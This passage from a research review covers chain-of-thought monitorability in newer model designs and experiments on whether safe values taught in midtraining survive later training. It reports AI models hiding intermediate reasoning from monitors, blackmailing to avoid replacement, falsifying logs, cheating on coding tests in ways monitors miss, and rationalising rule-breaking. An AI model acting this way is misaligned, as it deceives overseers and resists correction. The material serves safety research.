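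To find out which figure is more appropriate, they restricted the lists of numbers so that only candidate words with a probability above 3% kept their individual weights. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of these candidates matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text. The lists therefore seem to consist mostly of guesses about that text. But the restricted model still passed on the exact probability of each remaining candidate, which can carry more information than the words alone.

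Monitors could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's responses as from Gemma 4's, although DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which are usually harder to monitor. This may be partly because its responses were often long enough to fill several canvases, and the model passes only ordinary text from one canvas to the next.

Within a canvas, the model sometimes reasoned in ways that the finished text didn't show. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. Sometimes it first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it. A monitor would have needed the intermediate rounds to see this.

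Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless classify DiffusionGemma as deep, because pretraining gave the lists of numbers no clear human meaning. They expect the methods for interpreting such states to work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues themselves warn that heavy RL based only on outcomes, or a different design, could make these states much more opaque. Only the higher figure therefore holds whatever the model learns. The lower figure of 1.1 depends on how this model uses its lists, which further training could change.

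Some other diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, pass only tokens from one round to the next, so they stay shallow under both definitions. Sheffield and colleagues still suspect that these models' reasoning would be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought, because so many words can change at once.

### "Within a factor of two of GPT-4"

In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the figure to this post and notes that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail,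 OpenAI referred it back to the post.

If the figure is right, Astra is much shallower than the latent-reasoning designs, which could be hundreds or thousands of times as deep. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't check the claim. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, because the loops run before the model writes each token.

GPT-4 is also an old point of comparison. At 22% a year, ordinary scaling would have roughly doubled depth in the three and a half years since GPT-4, though open models have hardly become deeper in that time. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's later models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

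Pachocki's figure makes the substantial drop in monitorability more worrying in one respect, because even if Astra is two or three times as deep as its predecessors, that is a small change compared with latent reasoning. A modest increase in depth may matter more than the theory suggests, or the text may have become less informative for reasons unrelated to depth. Pachocki expects problems of the second kind. He said that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and that OpenAI was working to strengthen it (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

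Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Such a standard could include depth, because a developer can calculate it before training. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their designs secret report a model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a publicly known model.

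Even with a ceiling on depth, other rules would have to keep the text readable. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results with each model and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, a developer could go back to an earlier snapshot, though that might mean losing some of the capability added since.

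## Do values taught early survive later training that does not contradict them?

Language models write readable reasoning partly because pretraining gives them a preference for ordinary language, which nobody had to design. Several research teams have similarly tried to create a preference for safe behaviour by training a model on documents about well-behaved AI before post-training. Later training on mathematics and programming contains little evidence about how an AI should treat its overseers. An ideal Bayesian learner would therefore keep the preference at full strength, just as it kept its original odds between the honest rule and the lookalike.

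A neural network may lose values it was taught early during later training, even if that training does not contradict them, because the same weights produce all its behaviour. Changing those weights to improve its mathematics could also change how it responds to a shutdown order.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models learn how an AI is likely to behave from what people write about AI, much of which describes AI going wrong. They tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The baseline model got ordinary text, and the second got text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice.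 The AI chooses the safe action in one model's documents and the harmful action in the other's, and the documents explain why it rejected the alternative.

The test consists of 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals in the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The harmful action always brings an advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers measured how often each model picked the harmful action, averaging over four wordings and both orders of the answers. A model that always picked the first answer would score 50%.

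They wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Before post-training, the models chose the harmful action at these rates:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
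| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained earlier on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline.

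The gap between these two models therefore narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. In log-odds, where an ideal learner's lead would stay constant, the gap fell from about 2.1 nats to about 1.7. Most of the effect seems to have survived, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the rates are averages over many questions.

The post-training wasn't completely neutral, since about 150,000 of the conversations and 26,000 of the pairs dealt with safety. These mostly covered refusing toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself, so the post-training may have left the tested behaviour largely unchanged. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI also did better than the baseline after post-training, though not as well as the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

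The documents didn't have to come early. In another version, Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of training before post-training, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, that model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had the documents throughout. If the effects of the earliest training were especially persistent, the difference would probably be larger. This is encouraging for developers, because adding a midtraining stage costs far less than repeating pretraining.

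The test has serious limits. The baseline's 45% is close to chance, so the small model may have had no clear preference rather than an inclination to misbehave. The fall to 9% is still a real change, but choosing the better of two written answers is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The post-training included no RL, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

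### What remains after reasoning training?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a larger model with much heavier post-training. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misbehaving AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems.

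None of the three received any safety training, so this is closer than the original experiment to the case where later training does not address the value. They also ended up about equally capable. How much of the documents' effect remained depended on how closely a test resembled the documents.

On Tice's two-option questions, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best, and the one trained on documents about misbehaving AI did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

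The chat tests covered a wider range of behaviour, including deceiving users, blackmailing someone to avoid replacement and removing safety checks that slow down a task. The two models with extra documents mostly scored about the same. The one given documents about well-behaved AI blackmailed less, but the one given documents about misbehaving AI scored better on a benchmark for concern about people's long-term well-being. On every chat test, both did at least as well as the model without extra documents.

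In the agentic tests, each model had to act on its own over several steps and had chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming tasks. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best on tests of whether it would collude with another AI or falsify logs, but worst on one that involved checking a long document. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three models didn't differ significantly.

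Outside the two-option questions, RL mattered more than the documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as RL went on, even though the RL included no safety training. OpenAI described these results as early and negative, and listed possible reasons, including too few documents, the wrong kind of documents or adding them at the wrong stage.

One of the researchers behind the original study replied that more had persisted than the headline suggested. The differences on the two-option questions had survived heavy RL, and the documents had also helped in chat, especially early in RL. Some agentic results had also improved, on tests that the documents targeted more directly. The researcher agreed that descriptions of good behaviour don't carry over easily to agentic tasks, but added that the team had made the documents in about three days and that better ones could do much more.

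### Teaching principles instead of examples

Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) developed Model Spec Midtraining, named after the specifications in which developers set out how a model should behave. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes the method as training a model first on synthetic documents about a specification and then on example answers that follow it. One specification centred on impermanence and aimed to make a model less likely to harm people for its own benefit. The documents are meant to raise the odds of the intended motive before the model sees the examples, which other motives might fit equally well.

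Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their documents discussed Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and they added fictional stories about AI systems that live up to it. They tested the result in a fictional scenario where an AI with access to a company's email could try to avoid its shutdown by threatening to reveal an employee's affair. The documents and stories weren't about blackmail, but they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

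Their explanation is that a model falls back on its pretraining prior in situations that safety training doesn't cover. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 used ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail scenario requires the model to use tools. The model may therefore treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and do what an AI in such a story usually does. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Safety training seems to have linked good behaviour partly to the name Claude, leaving the pretraining prior in place for other AI characters.

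To test whether the improvement lasted, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with RL. Before RL, one had received only generic fine-tuning. The other three had trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those had then trained on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour or of answers about the model's own values. A shorter account of the work, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the versions that were better behaved at the start of RL stayed better behaved than the others throughout.

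However, this RL rewarded harmless behaviour. The result shows that later safety training didn't make the documents redundant, but not that their effect would survive neutral training. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if RL rewarded cheating.

Desiree Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a more neutral test on a 120-billion-parameter model. They midtrained four versions on documents based on Anthropic's constitution and a fifth on ordinary text alone. Immediately after midtraining, the first four blackmailed an average of 18.5 percentage points less often than the fifth. The difference was 18.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 17.5 points after further training on school mathematics problems.

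All five models blackmailed more often after the ordinary fine-tuning, but the gap between them hardly changed. This is roughly what one would expect if the later data affected every model equally and the original difference carried over. The documents also improved behaviour at first when a user pressed the model over two turns, when values conflicted, and when the model was told that nobody was monitoring it, but those advantages disappeared after fine-tuning. The later training was also much smaller than a commercial developer's and included no RL.

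### When unrelated training isn't neutral

In July 2026, de la Fuente and Conmy tested whether harmless training would wash out the values that Li's team had installed in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Li's team had released two versions of the model. They had trained one only on example answers that followed the specification, and had midtrained the other on documents first. De la Fuente and Conmy trained both versions further on generic questions with answers in Qwen's own style, and measured how often each version chose murder or exfiltration (secretly moving data out of a system) in fictional scenarios.

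Both versions moved back towards the original model's behaviour. At its worst point, the one trained only on examples had lost 88% of its improvement, while the midtrained one had lost 39%. If the installed values had cut the rate of harmful choices from 50% to zero, for instance, these losses would raise it to 44% and about 20%, respectively.

De la Fuente and Conmy ran this test with a single random seed, so some of the difference could be chance. The midtrained version had also received more training on the specification, so its advantage could come from the amount of training rather than the stage or the kind of text. Still, the comparison suggests that training on documents can make a value more durable, and that training on unrelated material can remove a good part of it.

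The likelihood calculation suggests why training on unrelated material might erode the new values. The generic answers contain no evidence about murder, but they are typical of the original Qwen, so the original weights should predict them slightly better than the modified ones do. Each answer is therefore weak evidence for the original weights. Consistent with this, the model's scores on difficult science questions fell during the earlier training on answers that Claude wrote, and recovered during the same harmless training that eroded the values.

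In a separate experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's own answers into the values training from the start. This recovered most of the lost scientific ability and preserved the safer behaviour. Adding the same kind of answers after the values training restored the ability but weakened the safer behaviour. A developer may therefore be able to protect a value by teaching it alongside ordinary material, so that the model learns to combine the two.

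A smaller study, Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), found much faster erosion. They chose compassion for animals because ordinary safety training rarely deals with it. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents linking AI with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies standard instruction training unrelated to animals.

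| Unrelated examples since the values training | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 40% |
| 2,500 | 48% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 52% | 52% |

Most of the documents' advantage was gone after training on 2,500 unrelated examples, and the difference that remained after 5,000 wasn't statistically significant. But the second copy improved during this training, so the smaller difference doesn't mean that all the compassion disappeared. In another comparison, a model trained on documents about animal welfare showed more compassion for people than one trained on documents about urban density, and that difference remained after further instruction training.

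The study is small, with only 26 test questions, and it used a language model to grade the answers. The copy trained on documents also saw about 27 times as much relevant text as the other. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result may differ from Tice and colleagues' because they added the documents after the model had been trained as an assistant, not before. If so, the new value was a late addition, and Ji and colleagues' experiments suggest that late additions are the first to be lost when a model returns towards its pretrained behaviour.

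### Persistence, salience or resemblance?

The simplest explanation for the lasting effects is that the early prior persists wherever later training doesn't contradict it. Cho's nearly constant gap in blackmail rates is the best evidence for this, and the effect of Claude's name also fits. But the explanation also implies that a model trained on documents about misbehaving AI will behave worse than one trained without them. In OpenAI's chat tests, models trained on such documents often behaved better, and the same happened in Tice's experiment after post-training.

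That result makes more sense if the documents mainly make a topic salient. Documents about misbehaving AI still teach a model what deception and sabotage look like, and which of two actions people would consider harmful. OpenAI suggests that a model with this knowledge may learn good behaviour from RL more easily. In Bayesian terms, the documents would make both the safe and harmful hypotheses more probable relative to hypotheses that don't involve the issue, without favouring either. Later training could then determine which of the two the model adopts.

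Salience can't explain everything, because the direction of the documents clearly mattered on the two-option questions. Before post-training, the rate of harmful choices was 9% with one set of documents and 51% with the other. Greater salience could improve the scores without improving the model's values. OpenAI warns that the documents may make a model better at recognising that it is being tested, and a model that behaves well only in tests would produce the same results.

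The tests may also resemble the training documents too closely. Tice's team wrote thousands of documents for each of the matching questions, so a model could do well by recalling what the AI did in almost the same situation. The good results on the textbook questions rule out simple memorisation, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both cover familiar topics in AI safety. Two other findings support this concern. OpenAI found that the effect fades with distance from the training documents, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that documents help less without worked examples of the desired behaviour. However, the stories in Kutasov's experiment reduced blackmail without being about it, which close resemblance cannot easily explain.

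A single experiment could separate these explanations by training four models on document sets of equal size. As before, one set would describe well-behaved AI and another would describe misbehaving AI. The third would present the same dilemmas without revealing what the AI does, and the fourth would cover an unrelated subject. OpenAI's third model skipped the document stage, so its comparison can't show whether the topic helped or any extra text would have helped as much. After identical neutral RL, people who hadn't seen the documents would test all four models in both familiar and very different situations.

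| Main explanation | Tests close to the documents | Distant tests |
|---|---|---|
| The prior persists | Well-behaved AI gives the best result, misbehaving AI the worst | Same order, before and after RL |
| The topic becomes salient | After RL, all three sets on the topic beat the unrelated one by similar amounts | Same pattern |
| The tests resemble the documents | Well-behaved AI gives the best result, misbehaving AI the worst | No difference, even before RL |

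Testing before RL matters because a value that never generalised to situations unlike those in training can look the same after RL as one that generalised and then washed out. If the models differed on tests of such situations before RL but not afterwards, the prior would have washed out even though nothing in the later training contradicted it. The researchers would also need several runs of each version and some tests that a model couldn't easily recognise as tests.

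No single row of the table fits all of OpenAI's results. The results on two-option questions fit persistence or resemblance, the chat results mostly fit salience, and the agentic results fit resemblance or washing out. More than one explanation could be right, since a value can last through long training and still apply only to a narrow range of situations. That would seriously limit the safety benefit of teaching values early, because the main attraction is that those values might also cover situations nobody has thought of. Developers would instead have to write documents about each kind of dangerous situation in advance.

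## What happens when later training rewards the opposite?

In most of the experiments with documents about well-behaved AI, later training was mostly unrelated to the values that the documents taught, but developers can't count on this in practice. A grader may reward a wrong answer because it sounds right, and a coding exercise may reward a program that passes the tests by cheating. By the log-odds rule, a modest number of such examples could outweigh a very strong prior, because they bear directly on the disposition in question.

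### A shipping office with two motives

Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk's motive could be to maximise profit, which means hiring the cheapest crew, or to follow a charter that does not take cost into account. The charter excludes crews that lack the skill or speciality for the voyage or have already done three runs that week, then ranks the rest, with those that have had the fewest runs that year first.

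In one example, five crews bid for a voyage with a difficulty of 4. A crew called Kest has a skill of 5 and the others have 2 or 3, so the charter allows only Kest. Kest also quotes the lowest price, 405 coins, and the next lowest is 510, from a crew called Uvara. A clerk who cared only about profit would also choose Kest, so nobody could tell from this example which motive the clerk had. If Uvara had quoted 300 coins, the two motives would have led to different choices.

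The researchers midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI clerks who follow the charter. A second copy got documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a third got unrelated text. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 ambiguous examples like Kest's. In other versions, they replaced 164 of these examples (2%) with ones where the motives conflict and the clerk either always follows the charter or always maximises profit. They then tested every version on new voyages where the motives conflict. The table shows how often each version chose the charter's crew.

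| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The documents shaped the model's behaviour when the examples were ambiguous, but 164 examples favouring profit cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%. The rate also fell in smaller models, from 65% to 9% in a 12-billion-parameter model and from 75% to 5% in a 27-billion-parameter one.

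Adding many more charter documents hardly helped. With a billion tokens about the charter instead of 190 million, the large model's rate still fell to 17%. The examples were very effective by themselves. In the model trained only on unrelated text, 164 examples favouring the charter raised the rate from 37% to 77%, about three quarters of the increase produced by 190 million tokens of charter documents.

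Contrary examples changed the profit model less than they changed the charter model. After 164 examples favouring the charter, the profit model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the charter's crew 38% of the time.

After training on the 164 examples, the charter model answered questions about the charter as well as before, recited the rules when asked how it would pick a crew, and still claimed to put rules before profit. A developer who tested the model only by talking to it would have missed the change.

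### Does Bayes' rule predict the reversal?

The 8,028 ambiguous examples, 98% of the fine-tuning data, are equally probable under both motives, so they don't change the odds, and the other 2% didn't have to outweigh them. Those 164 examples contain all the evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive is right, and they all favor the same one.

Suppose one label in a hundred is wrong, as with the honest rule and its lookalike. Each of the 164 examples then favours profit by 99 to 1, or 4.6 nats, so together they provide about 750 nats. The charter would remain more probable only if the prior favoured it by more than 10³²⁷ to 1. Bayes' rule therefore predicts the direction of the result, and making the initial preference several times stronger shouldn't have made much difference.

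The size of the change is harder to reconcile with the theory. Expressed as odds, the charter model's choices went from 90:7 in favour of the charter to 82:13 against it (the remaining choices were other crews or unreadable answers). That is a shift of 4.4 nats, slightly less than an ideal learner would make after one example. The network abandoned the charter, but it needed far more evidence than the theory predicts.

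An ideal learner would also keep any lead that its prior gave it. Before the contrary examples, the model trained on the charter documents was 2.9 nats ahead of the one trained on unrelated text. After 164 examples favouring profit, that lead had shrunk by almost two thirds, to 1.1 nats. In the opposite test, the lead from the profit documents fell only from 2.5 nats to 2.3 after 164 examples favouring the charter. Profit maximisation might be easier to retain because it is a simpler rule than a charter with seven clauses. But Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

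The analogy also leaves unclear what counts as evidence. About half of the charter documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the rules, so the model had already seen far more demonstrations of the charter than of profit-seeking. A learner that gave all of these equal weight would have stayed with the charter. Arguably, the model was right to discount the stories about other clerks because they are weak evidence of what this clerk should do. The fine-tuning examples may also have had more influence simply because they came last and had the same format as the test.

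Finally, a learner with two hypotheses has to believe one or the other, but the network could keep praising the charter while choosing the cheapest crew. It also seems to have learned something between the two motives. The original charter model chose the charter's crew almost regardless of price. After training on the 164 examples, it chose that crew less often as the extra cost rose, a trade-off that neither strict motive involves.

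Another version of the experiment supports the same conclusion. Baines and colleagues made 10% of the examples favour the charter and 10% favour profit, and left the rest ambiguous. If the learner had to settle on one of the two rules, this evidence would cancel out and its prior would determine which. Instead, most of the documents' effect disappeared. That makes sense if the learner can also adopt a mixed policy, because the data then favour the mixture over either pure rule, however strong the original preference was.

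### Rules that nobody demonstrated

The researchers tested whether midtraining covers situations that developers can't demonstrate. They fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the charter, but in which two of its seven clauses never affected the choice. These were the limit of three runs a week and the tie-break in favour of crews that had deferred more runs that quarter. The documents had described both clauses.

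The models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, whether or not they had read about the charter. On the other two clauses, the documents about the charter raised the large model's rate of following them from 19% to 53%, and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The examples fit the whole charter and the five-clause version equally well, so the prior should have determined which one the models followed. Millions of tokens about the full charter evidently produced only a modest preference for it.

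Even this partial success depended on the documents containing worked examples. In a test with a 12-billion-parameter model and ambiguous fine-tuning data, midtraining on the usual documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, but the rate reached only 37% when the documents described the charter in general terms alone. This is a problem for teaching a model how to behave in situations that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

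Baines and colleagues found a similar weakness with an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and there is a third truth value, Perhaps, besides True and False. The models learned eight unusual rules in midtraining, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. As fine-tuning went on, the models used those four rules more and the other four less, even though no example broke the other four.

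The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. In a 26-billion-parameter model, they made a clear difference after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples. The researchers then used RL, rewarding the model for choosing the right crew without writing out any reasoning. After RL, the charter model was only about 8 percentage points ahead of one trained on unrelated text, and both tended to choose the cheapest crew.

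When Baines and colleagues let the model reason in writing, it often discussed the charter, sometimes in phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. They couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. If it made mistakes in applying the charter, the training data were less ambiguous than they looked. A model that followed the charter perfectly would earn the same reward as one that maximised profit, but a model that made mistakes would earn less, so RL would gradually favour the motive that was easier to carry out. Many safety rules also require judgement, so a cruder rule that would earn the same reward if both were followed perfectly could often earn more in practice.

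### When RL rewards breaking the rules

In the invented shipping office, hiring the wrong crew harms no one. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied rules closer to those that developers use. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. Two arbitrary preferences in the constitution, for certain cheeses and for America, made it easy to measure how much of it the model had learned. They then used RL to reward the model for breaking the rules.

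In one experiment, RL rewarded harmful answers to dangerous requests, but only when the requests were written in a particular style. Halfway through the RL, the models with character training gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in that style, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the two rates were about equal. Character training had delayed the change but not prevented it, which is roughly what we would expect if it had made the rewarded behaviour rarer at the start but not absent.

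The delay doesn't seem to have come from the rule against harm. When Khursheed and colleagues left that rule out of the constitution, the model learned to give harmful answers about as slowly as the other models did. It also made little difference whether the constitution gave no reasons for its rules, said that they applied because the constitution assigned them, or derived them from a broader value. This goes against the hope that a model will hold a rule more firmly if it learns the reason for it, although the reason here, a commitment to American interests, was rather artificial.

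The researchers continued to reward obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts during the same RL, but this helped only somewhat, and the rate of harmful answers still reached 65% by the end. This is probably because those prompts didn't cover the disputed case. A model that always obeys the constitution would earn the same reward on them as one that obeys it except when requests come in the special style. More rewards on those prompts therefore don't change the odds between the two policies, while every reward for a harmful answer favours the one with the exception.

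The character training did change how the models explained themselves. By the end of RL, they had first argued that the rules didn't apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the model reasoned that a makeshift blade was "just a small weapon". The original model more often treated the request as an ordinary problem and offered no justification. RL had rewarded the answers without grading the reasoning, so the models could keep referring to their rules as long as they found a way around them. Showing them the constitution again didn't restore their earlier refusals.

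In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating in programming exercises. On one set of impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The models with character training also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. If this result holds more widely, a disposition that later rewards override could in one respect be worse than none, because the model may break the same rules in ways that are harder to detect.

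But some of the earlier training survived, mostly outside the tasks where RL rewarded breaking the constitution. After learning to cheat at programming, the models with character training still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks, such as writing a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. After the RL that rewarded harmful answers, they lied barely more than before on a test of honesty, while the original model's lying increased more.

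### Damage in one area and protection in others

An experiment at OpenAI shows a similar division. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness, caution about risks and openness to correction in realistic conversations, which made up 5% of the RL data. They then fine-tuned the resulting model, and one that hadn't had any RL, to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell. Higher scores mean better behaviour.

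| Test | Fall after RL on beneficial traits | Fall without RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| General misalignment | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's specification | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The earlier RL reduced the damage by an average of only 0.07 on the two medical tests, which measure what the fine-tuning directly targeted, and by 0.26 on the other three tests. Without the earlier RL, learning to give bad medical advice made the model behave much worse in areas unrelated to medicine, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

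Priors can explain this pattern. A model trained on examples of bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice, or to behave badly in general. Both fit the examples about equally well, so earlier training can determine which one the model learns. A prior that can't stop a model from learning the rewarded behaviour may still limit how far the model generalises from it.

However, the comparison has a serious confound. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that only the model that held up better had gone through RL, so the protection might come from large amounts of RL in general rather than from the beneficial traits. They call the evidence preliminary. For most of the study they used a fairer baseline, a model given the same amount of ordinary RL, but they tested persistence against it only with harmful prompts. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered that model's average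 score by 0.25, compared with 0.12 for the model trained on beneficial traits. This suggests that the traits themselves offer some protection against pressure, though a model that resists a prompt may not resist further training.

Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and others on training models against scheming, which means pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. According to their summary, the effect of this training weakened only slightly during further RL on capabilities. That is encouraging, but RL on capabilities doesn't necessarily reward scheming. The result is therefore closer to the experiments with neutral later training, and it doesn't show whether the effect would last if later training rewarded scheming.

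### Does it help to keep the earlier evidence?

A Bayesian learner never discards evidence, but ordinary training on new data may undo what a network learned from earlier data. Researchers sometimes counter this with replay, which mixes earlier examples into later training. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) tested how much replay protects a rule of conduct in small neural networks in *Alignment by Socialization*.

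The networks had to choose between completing a task and observing a rule in 144 different situations. In 60 of these, the simulated human judges never rewarded completing the task, so completing it counted as a violation. The networks trained first on about 139 simulated judgements per situation, then in an environment that rewarded only completing the task, whatever the rule. In this second phase, some networks trained on each new observation alone, while others drew their training examples from every observation since the start of training. Both kinds took the same number of training steps on batches of the same size.

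Replay greatly reduced rule violations among the networks that learned to predict which action would be rewarded. Without it, they violated the rule more than 97% of the time after an average of only 3.5 contrary observations per situation. With full replay, they violated it 12% of the time after 21 contrary observations.

The second figure is close to what an ideal learner would do. Suppose the learner estimates how often completing the task is rewarded in a given situation, starts with every rate equally likely, and acts on its estimate. After h human judgements against the task and n later rewards for it, the probability of a violation is

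(1 + n)/(2 + h + n)

With h at 139 and n at 21, this gives about 14%. The learner reaches 50% only when n equals h, so reversing the lesson takes as many contrary observations as teaching it did. For a learner that forgets, such as one that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward after each observation, seven contrary observations are enough to reverse the lesson, however long the earlier training lasted.

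In theory, a strong start could protect the rule, since giving the ideal learner 10,000 imaginary observations in its favour has the same effect as 10,000 real ones. But high initial confidence doesn't necessarily protect the rule as a large stock of evidence would. Brennan and colleagues also considered a learner that begins 99% sure that the task is never rewarded in a certain situation, and otherwise treats all rates as equally likely. The first contrary reward rules out "never", and from then on the learner is as easy to retrain as one without that initial confidence. If both first learn from 100 human judgements, they both reach a violation rate of 50% after 100 contrary rewards.

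The results with language models also suggest that adding to the initial training is a poor way to make a value last. When Baines and colleagues used more than five times as many tokens of charter documents, the rate at which the charter model followed the charter rose only from 13% to 17%. Continuing to supply evidence for the value during later training seems more promising, provided the evidence covers the situations where the opposite earns a reward. Full replay met this condition for the small networks, because the stored judgements concerned the same 144 situations as the new rewards. The constitution rewards in Khursheed's experiment concerned other prompts and only slowed the change.

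If contrary rewards keep arriving, a fixed stock of old examples only delays the rise in violations. In the formula, the violation rate approaches 100% as n grows. To keep the rate low permanently, a developer has to keep adding evidence for the rule in proportion to the evidence against it. For the ideal learner, the long-run violation rate equals the share of observations that reward violations, so keeping it below 1% requires more than 99 observations in favour of the rule for each one against it.

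Occasional violations also begin long before the overall disposition reverses. After training on 1,000 human judgements, the ideal learner takes 1,000 contrary rewards to reach a violation rate of 50%, but a single copy will more likely than not have broken the rule at least once by the 37th contrary reward. If 100 copies are running at once, the chance that at least one has broken it passes 50% by the fourth. A value can therefore look durable on average and still fail early in a system with many users.

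Replay also preserves bad behavior. When Brennan and colleagues trained the networks in the task-only environment first, those without replay adapted to the human judges within about 30 rounds, cutting their violations to below 10%. The network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds. Developers who use replay therefore need to be confident about which experience is worth keeping.

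These networks received only two numbers describing each situation, and Brennan and colleagues don't claim that language models behave the same way. They propose a similar experiment on an open language model, with and without replay. It could show whether replay works at that scale, but it would start from situations where the researchers already know that the rewards are wrong. A developer who knew this could correct the rewards. In harder cases, nobody has noticed that training rewards the wrong behaviour, and a developer can only hope that the replayed examples cover them.
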